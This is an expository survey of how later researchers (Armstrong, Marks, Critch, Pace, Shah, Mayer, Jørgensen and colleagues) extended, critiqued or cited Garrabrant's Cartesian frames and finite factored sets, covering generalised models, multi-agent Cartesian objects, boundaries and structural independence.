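Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, translated Cartesian frames into his own formalism, generalised models, in February 2021. A generalised model has a set of features, a set of combinations of their values, and a function that gives each combination a weight, such as a probability. To turn a frame into a generalised model, Armstrong lists every triple of an option, an environment and a world. He gives a triple a positive weight if the option and the environment lead to that world, and zero otherwise.

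A morphism (g, h) between frames becomes a relation that links each triple (a, h(f), w) in the first model to (g(a), f, w) in the second. The translation preserves the options, the environments and the entries, and the relations compose as the morphisms do. The functor back to frames discards the weights. For example, an agent who expects rain one day in ten and an agent who expects it nine days in ten have different generalised models but the same Cartesian frame.

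Cartesian frames couldn't express expected utility, partly because they lacked probabilities. But Q also puts weights on the agent's own options, and Garrabrant had deliberately left out any account of what the agent will choose.

Armstrong's version also handles changes in the level of description more simply. A morphism between frames keeps every world fixed, so replacing detailed worlds with coarse ones moves a frame into a different category. With generalised models, the replacement is itself a morphism. In Armstrong's example, an agent can walk or stay at home and can think about green or red, and there may or may not be bears outside. Ignoring the colour reduces eight worlds to four, and a single relation connects the two models.

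Armstrong also argues that every morphism between frames comes from a morphism between generalised models, but the proof has a gap. It gives each option in the second model the combined weight of the options that g sends to it. When the driver gains a country road, g sends neither of the old roads to it, so it gets zero weight in all weather. Armstrong's condition requires a positive weight there, because taking the country road leads to a world. The construction fails whenever g sends nothing to an option in the second model, including in the basic case where an agent gains an option.

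### A table with more than two sides

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) uses frames to model a language model as a simulator of many characters. Marks replaces the two-sided table with a "Cartesian object" that has one dimension for each agent, so the vote by Jack, Kate and Luke becomes a 2 × 2 × 2 block of cells.

Marks's block shows how the votes combine, which is an advantage over Garrabrant's tensor product. The tensor product can produce extra columns because the separate frames lack this information. But Marks has to start from a fixed list of agents, which Garrabrant was trying to avoid. The block is also the normal form of a game with several players. If "environment" means everyone else's choices, an ensurable set is again one for which a single player is α-effective.

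Marks adds a graded version of ensuring, in which a set is "manageable" if an agent can bring it about with at least some probability θ, depending on how the others behave. Garrabrant had hoped for approximate notions of this kind, but Marks doesn't specify the probabilities of the others' choices, so one can't yet calculate with the definition. Marks also misstates "preventable" for ordinary frames by referring to environments outside the frame, though the version for many agents is right. The later argument about two optimizers with opposed preferences depends on their costs and doesn't use control or observation.

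### Boundaries

Andrew Critch, whom Garrabrant thanks in the opening post, wrote a series on the boundaries of living systems, such as cell membranes and national borders. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) gives the formal definition. It divides the state of the world, which changes probabilistically at each step, into an environment, an interior, and a boundary with an active part for actions and a passive part for perceptions. "Infiltration" measures how much the environment directly affects the next state of the interior and the active boundary, beyond what passes through the passive boundary. "Exfiltration" measures direct influence in the other direction, and both are zero for a perfect boundary.

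Critch remarks that this is a lot like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent split into boundary and interior. But Critch cites frames only in the comparison with related work and doesn't apply them. The definitions come from Markov chains and Pearl's diagrams, and Critch doesn't use morphisms, controllable sets or observable sets.

Garrabrant replied to the exchange in *boundaries vs frames*, which explains how the two ideas differ. A boundary sorts the objects in the world into inside and outside, while a frame factors the set of possible states. Every boundary gives a frame, because the state of the world consists of the state of the inside and the state of the outside, but most frames don't come from boundaries. For example, there are only three ways to divide three bits into one bit and the other two, but their eight states have 840 factorizations into a factor with two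 values and a factor with four. Garrabrant wants the extra frames for things like memes and algorithms, which have no definite place among physical objects.

He also used factored sets to describe a boundary with some thickness, which belongs to both the inside and the outside. In a row of three independent cells, for example, the first two could be the inside and the last two the outside. The inside and outside share the middle cell, so they are not orthogonal. Given the middle cell's state, the inside depends only on the first cell and the outside only on the third, so they are conditionally orthogonal.

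Garrabrant also writes in the reply that factored sets had largely been about finding "the one true underlying factorization", and that he no longer thinks things will be that simple. He may need several frames at once, with no single factorization beneath them. He adds that factored sets cannot express the direction of entanglement. When Critch suggested in the comments that "Cartesian factorizations" would be a clearer name than "Cartesian frames", Garrabrant answered that the benefit seemed small and that he cared more about building up factored sets.

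### A philosophical reading

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, endorsed the opening post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, in the forum's review of its best writing from 2020. In a review beneath the post, Pace wrote that it had provided a new philosophical perspective on life. Pace took from it the idea that having more agency means being able to force more facts about the world to be true. Someone who treats a constraint as fixed gives up agency over it, so coming to see it as open to change increases their agency, which corresponds to adding a row to the table.

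Pace didn't understand the idea after the first few readings of the mathematics, but did after working through examples. Pace endorsed the work explicitly for its philosophical value, and the endorsement doesn't depend on subagents, tensors or the theorem that an agent can't control what it observes. It is good evidence that the interpretation can change how a reader thinks. Garrabrant would probably have been content with that part of the response, since he had written that the perspective mattered more to him than the mathematical structure.

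### From explanations to a new theorem

Factored sets attracted more people who wanted to work on the mathematics. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized them for the Alignment Newsletter. His main example has six items of food and drink: chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet. The type of food (drink, dessert or savoury) and the temperature form a factorization, because there is exactly one item for each combination. The first letter and the number of words also form one. The first letter and the temperature don't, because lasagna and lava cake both begin with L and are both hot.

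Shah connected finite factored sets to machine learning. A neural network finds its own features instead of receiving a list from a person, so a theory of causal inference that doesn't take its variables as given would suit it. He also showed how the two frameworks fit together by treating the agent and environment of a Cartesian frame as two factors, and the frame's table as a function from their combinations to possible worlds. But he pointed out that, apart from a few small examples of inference, nobody had yet done the work that motivated the theory. He had followed each step of the proof of the fundamental theorem without gaining much intuition for why it holds.

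Magdalena Wache's illustrated introduction came out of a workshop on explaining research, and Wache thanked Leon Lang in it for feedback. Both later helped develop the idea by writing the 2024 paper on factored space models with Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell, a group that included people from outside MIRI.

Mayer's bibliography of April 2025 lists the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*. A year later, the research register of the IT University of Copenhagen still listed it as a working paper.

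Mayer also proved the most substantial result since then. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer 2024), a version of a master's thesis at the University of Bonn, extended the fundamental theorem to infinite sets, including those with infinitely many factors, where Garrabrant hadn't expected it to hold. Mayer changed the theorem's statement by fixing a reference distribution in which the factors are independent. The new theorem considers only distributions that keep the factors independent and give probability zero to every event that has probability zero in the reference. Two variables are independent given a third in all these distributions exactly when their histories are disjoint, apart from a set of outcomes with probability zero.

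Garrabrant's counterexample was the pair of events "all land heads" and "all land tails" for infinitely many coins. In Mayer's theory, at least one of these events has probability zero in the reference, and therefore in every distribution considered. That event is independent of everything, including itself. By the theorem, its history is disjoint from itself and therefore empty, so the two events are orthogonal after all.

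By the same reasoning, the question of whether only finitely many coins land heads has an empty history, since the probability that they do is always 0 or 1. Garrabrant had considered this treatment but preferred another. A drawback of Mayer's approach is that orthogonality depends partly on the reference distribution, because a different choice can make "all land heads" possible and give it a history containing every coin. Mayer suggests removing the reference distribution in future work.

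Mayer also argues that the theory generalizes Pearl's. D-separation determines which nodes of a causal graph are joined, and the order of ancestors determines which way each arrow points, so the two relations determine the graph. Orthogonality and "before" extend these relations to variables that aren't nodes.

### A citation from causality research

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) list the 2024 paper in the references of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, but they base their own theory on other work. Two of them work at a causality laboratory in Copenhagen, so the idea has reached specialists. They ask when a group of agents counts as one agent, which is close to the question behind Garrabrant's subagents. They answer that it does when treating the group's joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does.

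The main example Jørgensen and colleagues give is a learning system with two parts. An actor chooses actions that score well with a critic, and the critic tries to predict the rewards those actions bring. Neither part aims at the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does. The paper shows this by simplifying a causal model of the two parts into a model with one decision-maker. It also measures the extent to which different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent. Cartesian frames lacked the probabilities and utilities needed to measure this.

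One choice made by Jørgensen and colleagues bears on Garrabrant's complaint about deterministic variables. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible. If both utilities were nodes in a causal graph, each would determine the other logically, not causally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore keep utilities out of the graph and treat them as functions of its nodes. Factored sets were designed for this kind of relation and could represent the two utilities as variables with the same history, but keeping utilities out of the graph is simpler.

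### Who checked the novelty

Garrabrant acknowledged from the start that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, and justified the new name by "my specific interpretation about agency, which also highlights different mathematical questions". In a footnote, he also explained the name by analogy with linear algebra, where a frame is like a basis except that its vectors may be redundant. A Cartesian frame is similarly like a product except that different pairs may lead to the same world. No named critic appears to have accused Cartesian frames of repeating known mathematics.

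No named critic appears to have made this objection to factored sets either, though it would have been stronger there. Pace came closest, in an aside in the same review. He found it hard to believe that the integer sequence was new, because "Factorization of a set seems like the third thing you'd invent about sets". He named no earlier work, but his suspicion was sound, since group theorists had already been studying the same objects under the name "Cartesian decompositions".

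Cartesian frames quickly reached people who could check them. The first post gave the mathematical name for the object, "Chu space", and a reader who knew category theory was soon comparing the definition of a subagent with the standard definition of a subobject. Eleven months after that post, *Cartesian Frames* appeared as a preprint in category theory, with an abstract aimed at decision theorists and formal epistemologists. But the concepts closest to control and observation are in game theory, and few game theorists would find Cartesian frames through the term "Chu space". Vannucci, whose work on games as Chu spaces goes back to at least 2007, was an exception.

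Researchers in causality were the obvious specialists to respond to factored sets. Garrabrant compared his theory with Pearl's from the start, but three and a half years passed between the first talks and the 2024 paper, and another year and a half before Jørgensen and colleagues cited it. There is no sign that group theorists have responded. The count of factorizations has been in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences since April 2021, but under a name group theorists don't use.
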